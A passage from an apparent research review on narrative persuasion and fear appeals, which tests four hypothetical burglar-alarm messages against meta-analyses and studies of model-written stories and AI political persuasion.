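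Stories clearly persuade people more than no message does. Braddock and Dillard (2016) found average correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions, or between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, as Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe report in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (2021). *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations for films, television and radio across 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one. The average was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, where the margin of error included zero. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much a story affects people who come across it in ordinary life.

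Any general advantage of stories over statistics is probably tiny. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022; a different Xu) pooled 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants. The average correlation was 0.016 in favour of stories, which was not significant, and plausible values ranged from −0.014 to 0.045. Stories did better than statistics in health messages about prevention.

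Rahmani and colleagues also found no significant difference in 14 comparisons between stories and other messages with the same information, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. For attitudes, plausible effects ranged from a large disadvantage for stories to a very large advantage.

These findings are compatible. Suppose people rate their willingness to buy an alarm from 0 to 10. Those who see no message average 4, those who read only a burglary scene average 5, and those who read only the burglary rate also average 5. An experiment that compared the scene only with no message would show that the scene persuades, but not that stories persuade more than other messages.

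The choice of comparison matters just as much for the alarm messages. Comparing version C with no message measures the combined effect of the scene, the rate, the price and the recommendation. Comparing it with version A comes closer to measuring what the scene adds. Xu's result does not predict the outcome of the second comparison, because version C combines a story with a statistic.

Experiments like these also make people read or watch the message, but Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be attracting people who would ignore a lecture. On a crowded screen, people might read version C but skip version A.

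Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, examined whether the advantage of stories lasts. In 14 studies, mostly about health, stories beat non-story messages by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at follow-ups up to six months later. The gap persisted, but the effects of both kinds of message may have faded at the same rate. Rahmani and colleagues note that almost every study with both early and late measurements found some decline.

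The advantage was also limited to attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and stories did no better than other messages at changing beliefs. If the alarm scene worked the same way, readers might become keener to buy without raising their estimate of the burglary rate, so a study should ask about both.

Transportation explained very little of this advantage. In Oschatz and Marker's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, transportation accounted for about 0.01 of the immediate difference and had no significant role later. The estimate is weak because only seven studies measured the reader's involvement, but it does not support the idea that absorption is the main reason stories persuade.

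The effect of stories also varies a lot between experiments. One meta-analysis of health stories found a small average advantage over plain messages, a correlation of 0.06. O'Keefe and Hoeken later calculated from the same data that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −0.11 to 0.24, so a particular story may well do worse than a plain message. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) reviewed 17 meta-analyses and examined the spread of individual results as well as the averages. The spread is more useful than the average for evaluating a single message.

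Some stories appear to have no effect. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) randomly assigned people to answer questions about conspiracy beliefs either before or after watching an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government conspiracies and aliens. In the first study, 78 people in Belgium saw the whole episode. In the second, 166 people in Britain read a summary and saw the last eight minutes. Neither study found that watching increased conspiracy beliefs, and the combined data favoured no effect over a persuasive effect by about 20 to 1.

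Viewers mostly enjoyed the episode, so enjoyment was not enough to persuade them. Nera and colleagues suggest that the plot was too implausible and too far from ordinary life, and in their second study people who found it less plausible reported more counterarguing. The researchers measured attention and identification with the characters but did not use the Transportation Scale, so it is hard to know whether absorbed viewers resisted the message or few viewers were absorbed. A burglary is much more believable than an alien conspiracy, so this result gives little reassurance about version C.

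### Vivid detail without a story

Version C adds concrete detail as well as a story, and the detail might persuade by itself, though research on vividness gives this idea only limited support. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid messages generally persuade better than dull ones. In the 2012 analysis by van Laer and colleagues, features that made a plot easy to imagine had an average correlation of only 0.09 with transportation. That figure combines results for vivid descriptions with results from experiments that told readers to use their imagination.

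Vivid detail can also make a message less persuasive. Frey and Eagly (1993) found this effect when people were free to let their attention wander, apparently because the details distracted them from the arguments. Smith and Shaffer (2000) found that the effect depends on whether the vivid elements fit the point of the message. The mud and the open door in version C fit, since both are signs of a break-in. A version with long descriptions of the toddler's red coat and the smell of rain would be more vivid but might sell fewer alarms.

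Distraction can also help the persuader, because a reader who is busy picturing the scene may not notice that an argument is weak. This would benefit a company selling home alarms in an area with few burglaries.

A test by Green and Brock helps separate the effect of a story's detail from the effect of its events. They rewrote "Murder at the Mall" so that nobody dies and a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. The new version was the same length and kept much of the imagery and the interaction between the characters. Among 38 students, the murder story scored 73.9 for transportation and the bubbles story 62.3, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations.

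This comparison resembles Keeman's pairing of the college fund scene with its neutral version, and it suggests that what happens in a story matters a great deal even when much of the detail stays the same. It is not a clean test of situational affect, because the stabbing and the fit of giggles were probably described with different emotional words. Green and Brock also reported only transportation for this pair, so their results do not show whether the murder version changed more beliefs.

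### One story, three audiences

An experiment by Xu and colleagues provides the strongest reason not to score transportation from the text. They gave the same two messages to three groups of Americans. One message told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The other argued for the same childcare policies without characters or a plot. Participants rated their absorption and their counterarguing on scales from 1 to 7.

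| Audience | Transportation (story / argument) | Counterarguing (story / argument) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults from a national panel | 5.07 / 5.21 | 3.05 / 2.83 |
| 297 state legislators | 4.81 / 4.82 | 3.45 / 2.93 |
| 500 adults from an online research site | 5.30 / 4.95 | 2.63 / 2.73 |

The story was less absorbing than the argument for the national panel, equally absorbing for the legislators and more absorbing for the online group. It provoked more objections than the argument in the first two groups, but the difference in the third was not significant. Timing may explain part of this, because the online group took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. Any score computed from the text alone would have been the same for all three audiences. A word count or an LLM judge could at best predict a particular audience's reaction, and someone would have to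 check the prediction against real readers.

The results also fit the theory poorly. In the national panel, the story won more support than the argument among people who had opposed the policies, even though the panel as a whole found the story less absorbing and objected to it more. Among the legislators, the story reduced intention to promote the policies. A story can evidently persuade some people in a way that neither scale detects, so a low transportation score does not prove that a message is harmless.

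Counterarguing is still worth measuring, because stories reduce it slightly on average compared with other messages. Xu and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.13 from a meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun (2020), with wide variation between studies. The raw number of objections mostly reflects who already disagreed, since opponents of childcare spending will object to almost any message in favour of it. Researchers therefore need to compare groups randomly assigned to different messages.

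Suppose readers of version C list fewer doubts about the price and the burglary rate than readers of version A. Both groups saw the same figures, so the scene has probably reduced scrutiny, even if its readers report no fear. That result would be at least as informative as a high fear rating, because a reader can be frightened and still reason about the risk by asking whether 12 in 1,000 is a lot, or be calm and never think to ask.

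A silent reader may also have agreed after careful thought or stopped paying attention. One way to check for both is to plant the same mistake in versions A and C, such as describing 12 in every 1,000 homes as "nearly one home in eight" when it is about one in 83. If readers of version C remember the sentence as well as readers of version A but notice the mistake less often, neither careful agreement nor inattention explains their silence well.

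## Fear appeals: how a described threat moves people to act

The scene in version C may absorb a reader, but the message is also a fear appeal, because it presents a danger and then recommends a way to guard against it. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly about health and road safety, but public bodies still disagree about using them. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group in Ohio, believes they don't work.

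This research bears on the problem with word counts because psychologists define a fear appeal by what it describes and recommends, whatever its vocabulary.

### The four parts of a fear appeal

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, divides a typical fear appeal into two parts. The first covers the threat's severity (how much harm it would do) and the reader's susceptibility (how likely it is to affect them). The second covers the recommended action, including response efficacy (the belief that the action works) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out).

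Risk experts measure a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity. If a household has a 12-in-1,000 chance of a break-in each year, and a break-in costs $5,000, the expected loss is $60 a year, while a burglar alarm costs $360. This calculation leaves out distress, which may be the worst part of a burglary. Witte notes that the public rarely judges risks this way, and reacts more to whether a danger seems controllable, familiar or catastrophic.

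*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) illustrates the two threat components, susceptibility and severity, with statements that name no feeling. They come from messages in an older study of breast cancer. Two of the messages stated that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, and the high-susceptibility message added, "You also run that risk!" For severity, one message described a serious disease that kills many women, and another stated that doctors can cure some cases if they find them early.

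*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives similar examples for efficacy. In one HIV experiment, some messages said that condoms can prevent infection and others said that infection is possible even with a condom. Both statements are true, but the first should raise response efficacy and the second should lower it. In a study of people with bulimia, some messages described asking for help as easy and others as difficult, which changes self-efficacy.

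The same approach works for the four alarm messages. Following Bigsby and Albarracín, the table counts efficacy information only where it is explicit.

| Version | Emotional words | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain facts | 0 | Low: break-ins, but no consequences | Local rate | None | None |
| B, facts with emotional words | 3 | As A, with "terrifying" and "horrifying" added | Local rate | None | None |
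| C, plain scene | 0 | Higher: a parent and toddler may meet an intruder | Local rate and an ordinary homecoming | None | None |
| D, scene with emotional words | 3 | As C, with "terrifying" and "horrifying" added | As C | None | None |

Version C describes a more severe threat than version A without using any fear words. Version B calls break-ins terrifying but describes no harm, so a coder should record its adjectives separately from any consequences.

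Susceptibility is harder to code. All four versions give the same rate and none addresses the reader as "you", so none would count as high under the rule from the breast cancer messages. But many parents come home at six with a child, so the scene could make a burglary feel more likely to them. A coder can note that the setting is ordinary, but only readers can report whether it makes them feel more at risk.

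No version states that the alarm works or is easy to install. Readers can infer both from the recommendation and the price, but a reader who doubts either will find nothing in the message to change their mind.

### From threat to action, denial or indifference

Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals succeed and others fail, and first presented it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). It builds on an earlier distinction by the psychologist Howard Leventhal between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. The model has four steps:

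1. The reader judges the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, the process ends there and the message has no effect.
2. If the threat seems serious and likely, the reader feels afraid and judges the recommended action. Does it work, and can I do it? Where the message contains no answer, the reader falls back on experience and existing beliefs.
3. If perceived efficacy outweighs perceived threat, the reader tries to control the danger. Attitudes, intentions and behaviour shift towards the recommendation.
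4. If perceived threat outweighs perceived efficacy, the reader tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or turning against the message.

Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly someone responds, and perceived efficacy determines what kind of response it is.

Readers of version C could respond in three ways. Someone who lives on the tenth floor of a guarded building may decide the scene has nothing to do with them. A homeowner who believes alarms deter burglars and can afford $30 a month may sign up. A tenant whose landlord forbids alarms may be just as frightened but unable to act on it, and may conclude that burglars never target streets like theirs.

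The critical point, as Witte defines it, is the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People with very high efficacy never reach it, so a greater threat makes them more willing to act, while people with very low efficacy reach it at once. For those in between, a greater threat increases action up to the critical point and then reduces it. If this is right, a more frightening scene could sell more alarms to confident readers and fewer to doubtful ones.

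Witte's example of the first step is radon, a gas from the ground that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials advised 80 million households to test for it. Efficacy was high because the tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they thought their own radon levels were below average and underestimated the harm.

After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. Witte takes this as a sign that officials addressed the threat and neglected efficacy.

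In Witte's model, one way people control fear is by seeing the message as manipulative. The tenant might therefore call an accurate message manipulative because they can do nothing about the danger, while the homeowner would not object to the same text. Asking readers in a survey whether they felt manipulated will partly measure how helpless they felt.

### How well fear appeals work on average

Tannenbaum and colleagues carried out the largest test of fear appeals. They combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 independent samples and 27,372 participants. Every experiment compared a group that received a fear appeal with a group that received a less frightening message, a neutral message or no message. For each sample, the researchers averaged the results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure.

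The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the fear appeal ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group. Effects varied a great deal between experiments, and several features of the message and the recommended action went along with larger ones:

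| Feature | Samples | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy statement included | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| No efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Severity and susceptibility both raised | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Only susceptibility raised | 20 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
| Only severity raised | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Neither raised | 17 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
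| One-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

Effects were also slightly larger in samples with more women, by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points.

These results suggest that a fear appeal might work well for an alarm company. Signing up is a one-time action, even though the payments recur, and a scene like the one in version C might raise both perceived severity and perceived susceptibility. But the table compares experiments that also differed in topic, audience and many other ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show that adding an efficacy statement or asking for a one-time action caused the larger effects.

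The 0.29 also combines comparisons against no message with comparisons against milder messages, so it does not measure how much the scene in version C would add to version A.

### The dispute over people who doubt they can act

The main disagreement, over step 4 of Witte's model, is whether a threat still persuades people who think they can do nothing about it, has no effect on them, or backfires.

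Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages produced the most behaviour change, while strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. The behaviour result fits the model, but it also fits a simpler account in which threat and efficacy each help separately. Suppose willingness to buy an alarm starts at 3 out of 10, a threat always adds 1 point and an efficacy statement always adds 2. Readers who get both score 6, the highest of any group, although the threat adds just as much without the efficacy statement.

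The model requires the effect of the threat to depend on efficacy, which is called an interaction. In the example, the threat would add its point only for readers who also believed the alarm would help. Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, report that meta-analyses had consistently found separate effects of threat and efficacy but, with one exception, no such interaction.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured what people did instead of what they thought or intended. Only six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, and efficacy changed it by 0.71 when threat was high. Neither changed behaviour when the other was low. Peters and colleagues concluded that people should use threatening messages only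 after pilot studies have shown that the programme raises efficacy.

Tannenbaum and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from a much larger collection of studies. Fear appeals without efficacy statements still had a positive average effect of 0.21, so they rejected the hypothesis that such appeals backfire. They accepted the weaker hypothesis that these appeals work less well than those with efficacy statements.

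But a message that omits efficacy information can still reach people with high efficacy. Most readers of a leaflet about tetanus already believe that the vaccine works and know where to get it. The 0.21 is therefore based on what the messages said, while Witte's model concerns what readers believe. The six studies come closer to testing the model because the experimenters varied efficacy, although six studies may be too few to settle a dispute this large.

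Bigsby and Albarracín improved on the earlier work by distinguishing between messages that omitted efficacy information and messages that cast doubt on the action or the reader's ability. They analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counting only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 with positive information about response efficacy and 0.18 without it. Positive information about self-efficacy made no difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without).

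Messages that cast doubt on efficacy did not backfire significantly either. The average effect was 0.23 when they questioned whether the action worked and 0.09 when they questioned whether the reader could do it. These figures come from only 17 and 10 comparisons, perhaps because many researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence that they can protect themselves.

The finding on self-efficacy is weaker than it looks, because two-thirds of the comparisons involved no information about it and only one report had varied it independently of response efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín can conclude only that adding self-efficacy information to response-efficacy information brought no detectable extra benefit.

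They also examined 19 comparisons in which every participant saw a highly threatening message and only the efficacy information differed. Positive efficacy information added 0.79 standard deviations, close to the 0.71 in the six studies. The two sets may share some experiments, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, both figures are more than twice the usual effect of the threat itself. Evidence that the solution works seems to account for much of a message's effect on readers who are already worried.

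The argument resumed in 2018, when the three researchers behind the six-study analysis and two colleagues called the belief in fear appeals false. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarises their case that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit.

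Overall, the evidence suggests that fear appeals have a weaker effect when efficacy is low, but it gives little support to the claim that they backfire on average. An average effect near zero could still include some readers who act and others who retreat into denial. The dispute also matters less for home alarms than for cigarettes, because phoning a security company is much easier than giving up nicotine. People who can afford the service will therefore mostly have high self-efficacy, and they are more likely to doubt that an alarm stops burglars.

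### Fear words, depicted threat and felt fear

Researchers and the public often use "fear" for three separate things: the fear words in a text, the threat the text depicts and the fear a reader feels. Shen and Dillard criticise the term "fear appeal" because threat is a feature of the message and fear is one of its possible effects.

To test another theory, Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether each message contained the word "death". They counted messages about smoking or HIV as not mentioning death if the word was absent. Among experiments that measured outcomes on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages with the word and 0.34 for messages without it. The topics differed, so the word itself may not have weakened the messages, but a tool that searched for it would have been a poor guide to how persuasive they were.

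Depicting a threat does not always cause fear either. Shen and Dillard describe a study of public service announcements about AIDS in which only two-thirds of the fear appeals frightened people. Of the same appeals, 97% changed at least two emotions, and three-quarters changed three or more. Readers of version C might likewise feel angry at the burglar or sorry for the parent, and a questionnaire that measured only fear would miss both.

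Most studies of fear appeals did not measure how afraid people felt. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues included a measure of fear. In those samples, fear appeals raised fear by one standard deviation on average, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The researchers describe their results as effects of depicted fear because they cannot show that felt fear caused them.

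Road safety messages can frighten people much more than they persuade them. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) found a correlation of 0.64 between receiving a threatening message and feeling afraid, equivalent to a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations between groups of equal size. But the 27 driving samples in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues had an average persuasive effect of only 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. A developer who used felt fear to measure persuasion would badly overestimate how persuasive these messages are.

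### How fear rises and falls in one reader

Even studies that measure felt fear usually do so once, after the message. Shen and Dillard argue that a single measurement cannot test one of the oldest ideas in the field. In the 1950s Hovland, Janis and Kelley proposed that fear works like hunger. The message makes someone afraid, the recommendation brings relief, and the relief rewards them for accepting the recommendation. On this view, persuasion depends on fear rising and then falling within the same person.

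Researchers have often confused this with the claim that, across people or messages, moderate fear persuades better than strong fear. The evidence is against that claim. In the 21 samples Tannenbaum and colleagues found with at least three levels of depicted fear, the highest level did neither better nor worse than the middle one (difference −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). Shen and Dillard add that when researchers compare individuals, the most frightened tend to be the most persuaded. Neither result shows whether relief from fear affects persuasion.

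Suppose three people rate their fear from 0 to 4 before reading version C, after the scene and after the recommendation:

- One goes from 0 to 3 and back to 1, because the recommendation is a relief.
- Another goes from 0 to 3 and stays there.
- The third starts at 3 after a burglary next door, stays at 3 during the scene and falls to 1.

If each of them later reports their highest level, all three will answer 3. People seem to report something close to the peak. In one experiment with road safety advertisements, viewers turned a dial to record their tension from moment to moment, and the peaks correlated at 0.71 with ratings that a separate group gave afterwards.

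Shen and Dillard reanalysed an experiment by Dillard and Anderson in which students read about influenza and then about free vaccination on campus. The students rated their fear before the message, after the threat and after the recommendation. Those whose fear rose and then fell had more favourable attitudes towards vaccination. Separately, students whose fear peaked higher showed a larger increase in their intention to get vaccinated.

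Among students who were more afraid of needles, fear of the message rose and then fell, and the shape of that curve predicted their attitudes. Among the other students, fear rose but hardly declined, and the shape of the curve did not predict their attitudes. These findings come from one data set on one vaccine, with the minimum number of measurements needed to show a curve, although Bigsby and Albarracín cite two later studies that also found a curved relationship within individuals.

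Another weakness of the experiment is that its high-threat text had both more vivid language and a more personal story than its low-threat text, so the results can't show whether the wording or the situation caused the extra fear. The alarm messages are meant to avoid this problem.

### What to score in the text and what to ask readers

The research on efficacy suggests that the company could make version C more persuasive, without making it more frightening, by adding "Most burglars leave as soon as a monitored alarm sounds." This invented sentence contains no emotional word and describes no new danger, but it supplies the response-efficacy information that all four versions lack. A fear-word count would not detect the change. An LLM judge that gave each message a yes-or-no label for appeals to fear would also miss it, because version C would get the same label with or without the sentence.

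Evaluators should therefore score severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy separately, and count emotional words apart from these four scores. Scoring efficacy also helps identify which claims to check. For example, a message might calmly state that alarms deter burglars when burglars in fact ignore them. A high threat score does not prove manipulation, and neither does emotion in general.

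The added sentence could also reduce fear by the end of the message. In the influenza experiment, the high-threat text caused higher peak fear than the low-threat text, but the two groups reported similar levels after the recommendation. An evaluator who measured fear only after the recommendation might have judged the two texts equally frightening. It is safer to measure fear and other emotions before the message, after the threat and after the recommendation. Some readers should get the message without interruptions, because stopping to rate their fear may change it.

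Readers should also rate how severe and how likely a burglary seems, whether an alarm would help and whether they could get one. Those answers can distinguish the person on the tenth floor, who shrugged, from the tenant, who was frightened and could do nothing about it. Neither bought an alarm, so a study that counted only purchases would record the same result for both. (Whether fear cues from a language model go along with changes of belief in conversation is a separate question, which needs its own measurements.)

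## What experiments with model-written stories and scenes have found

People wrote most of the stories and fear appeals in the research on absorption and threat. A language model might write weaker scenes than a person, or readers might resist a scene because they know a machine wrote it. In either case, version C would persuade less than that research suggests.

In general, models and people persuade about equally well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The results depended heavily on the setting and how researchers used the model, so this average is a poor guide to how well model-written stories persuade.

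### The text and the label

Readers of a model-written story may react to the text itself or to their belief that a machine wrote it. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, separated these effects in three preregistered experiments. They took stories from earlier studies and had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own versions from those studies' descriptions and materials. They also varied the label, so some readers believed that a person had written a ChatGPT story or that AI had written a human one.

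Invented ratings of absorption on a seven-point scale show why the swapped labels matter:

| | Label: human author | Label: AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT text | 4.9 | 4.4 |

In this example, the label lowers absorption by 0.5, while the text lowers it by only 0.1. Researchers who used only true labels would compare 5.0 with 4.4 and might attribute the whole gap to ChatGPT's writing.

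In the real experiments, labeling a story as AI-written made readers less absorbed in it, led them to raise more objections and weakened beliefs that matched the story. The ChatGPT text itself had no such consistent disadvantage. Readers raised fewer objections to it than to the human text in the first and third experiments and about as many in the second. They were less absorbed by it in the second experiment and about equally absorbed in the other two. A university press release, published by Neuroscience News as *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, describes AI stories as less absorbing, but only one of the three experiments found this.

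In two experiments, readers objected less to ChatGPT's stories, even though they found them no more absorbing. This doesn't fit well with the theory that absorption stops readers from objecting. Chu and Liu suggest that fluent, logically coherent writing made the stories more believable.

ChatGPT also worked from stories that researchers had chosen or designed. The experiments therefore show that GPT-4 could retell a persuasive situation well, but not that it could invent one.

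Messingschlager and Appel (2022) also found a label effect. They gave people the same stories, attributed to either a human or an AI, and the AI label reduced absorption by about 0.45 standard deviations for stories set in the present day and by less for science fiction. By contrast, Green and Brock's labels of "fact" and "fiction" had little effect on absorption, so readers may care more about who wrote a story than about whether it happened.

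If researchers tell participants that a model wrote version C, they may measure a smaller effect than the alarm company would get by sending the same text under its own name. An evaluator who wants to know what effect the text can have should use the label, or lack of one, that readers would see.

### A hundred stories by students and a hundred by ChatGPT

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used 200 stories so that the result wouldn't depend on any single good or bad one. A hundred German students each had 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote stories on the same hundred topics. The researchers counted the words in each story with the German version of LIWC.

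| Share of words | Students | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Negative emotion | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| All personal pronouns | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| "I", "me", "my" | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Space, time and motion | 22.2% | 20.1% |
| Seeing, hearing and feeling | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Then 380 other people each read one story, with no mention of AI until the end. Readers rated the students' stories slightly more absorbing, at 4.90 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). They found the two sets equally enjoyable, original and thought-provoking.

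Positive-emotion words had no reliable relationship with absorption. A tool that counted these words would have rated ChatGPT's stories as more emotional, although readers were a little less absorbed in those stories. Pronouns, by contrast, accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption in a mediation analysis, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Pronouns themselves may not be the cause. Stories with many uses of "I" tend to have a narrator who takes part in the events, and Appel and colleagues suggest that this perspective helps readers enter the story. Nobody randomly assigned pronouns to stories, so other differences between the students' writing and ChatGPT's could also explain the result.

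A direct test would change the pronouns in a single text. Version C could begin, "You come home at six with your toddler and find the back door open." But using "you" would also make the burglary seem more likely to happen to the reader. Research on fear appeals treats this as a separate route to persuasion, so researchers would have to measure both absorption and perceived susceptibility to know which had changed.

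Readers in this study could not reliably tell which stories ChatGPT had written. Those who suspected AI tended to be less absorbed, with a correlation of −0.18. This fits the label experiments, but boredom could also have led readers to suspect that a machine wrote the story.

The study shows only that GPT-3.5 was slightly worse than students at absorbing readers, because it did not measure beliefs. This difference may depend on genre and model. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction stories more than those by graduate students.

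### Anecdotes, images and loaded words in bad arguments

An experiment on faulty reasoning comes closer to the comparison between versions A, B and C. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, took 200 short arguments, each containing one of five fallacies, such as generalising from too few cases or claiming that something is true because many people believe it. Four language models rewrote them to add emotion while keeping the faulty reasoning. The models used three strategies:

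- **Storytelling** adds a personal anecdote. One argument for paranormal activity gained a thrilling trip to a haunted hotel.
- **Imagery** adds a mental picture. An argument that ferrets must be good pets because more people are keeping them gained a description of ferrets darting around a room.
- **Loaded words** insert emotional language into the existing sentences, such as "a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan."

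Adding loaded words is like changing version A to version B, while adding storytelling and imagery is like changing A to C. The researchers also tried a fourth strategy, "vivid language", but dropped it because it often altered the reasoning.

The final set consisted of the 200 original arguments and 800 rewrites. Three people judged each argument. They chose which fallacy it contained, if any, named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing it was.

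Chen and colleagues scored fallacy detection with macro F1. For each type of fallacy, F1 combines the share of cases that readers caught with the share of their answers naming that type that were correct. Macro F1 is the average over the types, with a maximum of 1. The convincingness figures are in standard deviations from each reader's own average.

| Version of the argument | Fallacy detection (macro F1) | Convincingness |
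|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | 0.505 | +0.01 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | +0.10 |

Across the three strategies, detection was about 14.5% lower in relative terms than for the originals. It fell by about 10% for imagery, 16% for loaded words and 17% for storytelling.

Chen and colleagues call loaded words the most damaging strategy, which was true for three of the four models. Averaged across the models, however, storytelling scored 0.005 lower, a gap too small to support a ranking. The loaded-words average also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3-32B, whose rewrites scored 0.380, while the other three averaged about 0.50.

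The 14.5% also overstates how many fallacies escaped notice. Readers labelled about 91% of the original arguments and about 86% of the rewrites as fallacious in some way, a relative fall of 5.5%. Much of the 14.5% may come from readers who noticed a fallacy but named the wrong one. For someone deciding whether to buy an alarm, noticing a bad argument matters more than classifying it.

Every argument in the set was fallacious, so the experiment also can't show whether emotional framing makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or more willing to accept any argument. Adding sound arguments and checking how often readers wrongly rejected them would help to separate these explanations.

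The effects on convincingness were small. Storytelling was the most convincing strategy and loaded words the least, but they differed by only about 0.17 standard deviations. Readers gave the lowest possible score 59% of the time, which left little room for a strategy to lower the ratings. Chen and colleagues' textbook examples may have been too weak for framing to make them convincing.

Loaded words made fallacies harder to identify without making the arguments more convincing. A study that measured only whether readers agreed would have missed that effect.

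Both effects are hard to attribute to emotion. In a preliminary test, human judges disagreed with the model's intended emotion in 74% of cases. In the main study, only about half the arguments received an emotion label, and readers' agreement about which emotion they felt was close to chance.

Readers who reported fear scored lowest at identifying fallacies (0.283), followed by those who reported sadness (0.337), no emotion (0.437) and enjoyment (0.528). Fear may have interfered with readers' reasoning, but missing the flaw in an alarming argument may also have made them more afraid.

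The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the wording. The added scenes often contained emotional words such as "thrilling" and "joy". In the preliminary test, adding a story lengthened the text by an average of 24.5 words, while adding loaded words lengthened it by only 4.5. Some anecdotes also introduced new evidence, such as the haunted hotel story's claim that the visitors had captured proof. A reader who found that version less fallacious might have been responding to this claim.

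### Storytelling against information in political conversations

The largest experiments found no advantage for storytelling. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 models and 707 political positions. In each persuasive conversation, the model tried to persuade the participant of a position, using one of eight randomly chosen prompts. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

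The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes what each prompt asked for. The table gives each prompt's average effect across the studies and, for the third study, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation.

| Prompt | What the model should do | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
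| Free choice | Use any of the strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build narratives | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
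| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views first | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The basic prompt moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation, and the information prompt moved it by 10.6. Storytelling persuaded people about as well as the basic prompt did. The estimate of the difference is fairly precise, with plausible values from about −0.5 to +0.4 points.

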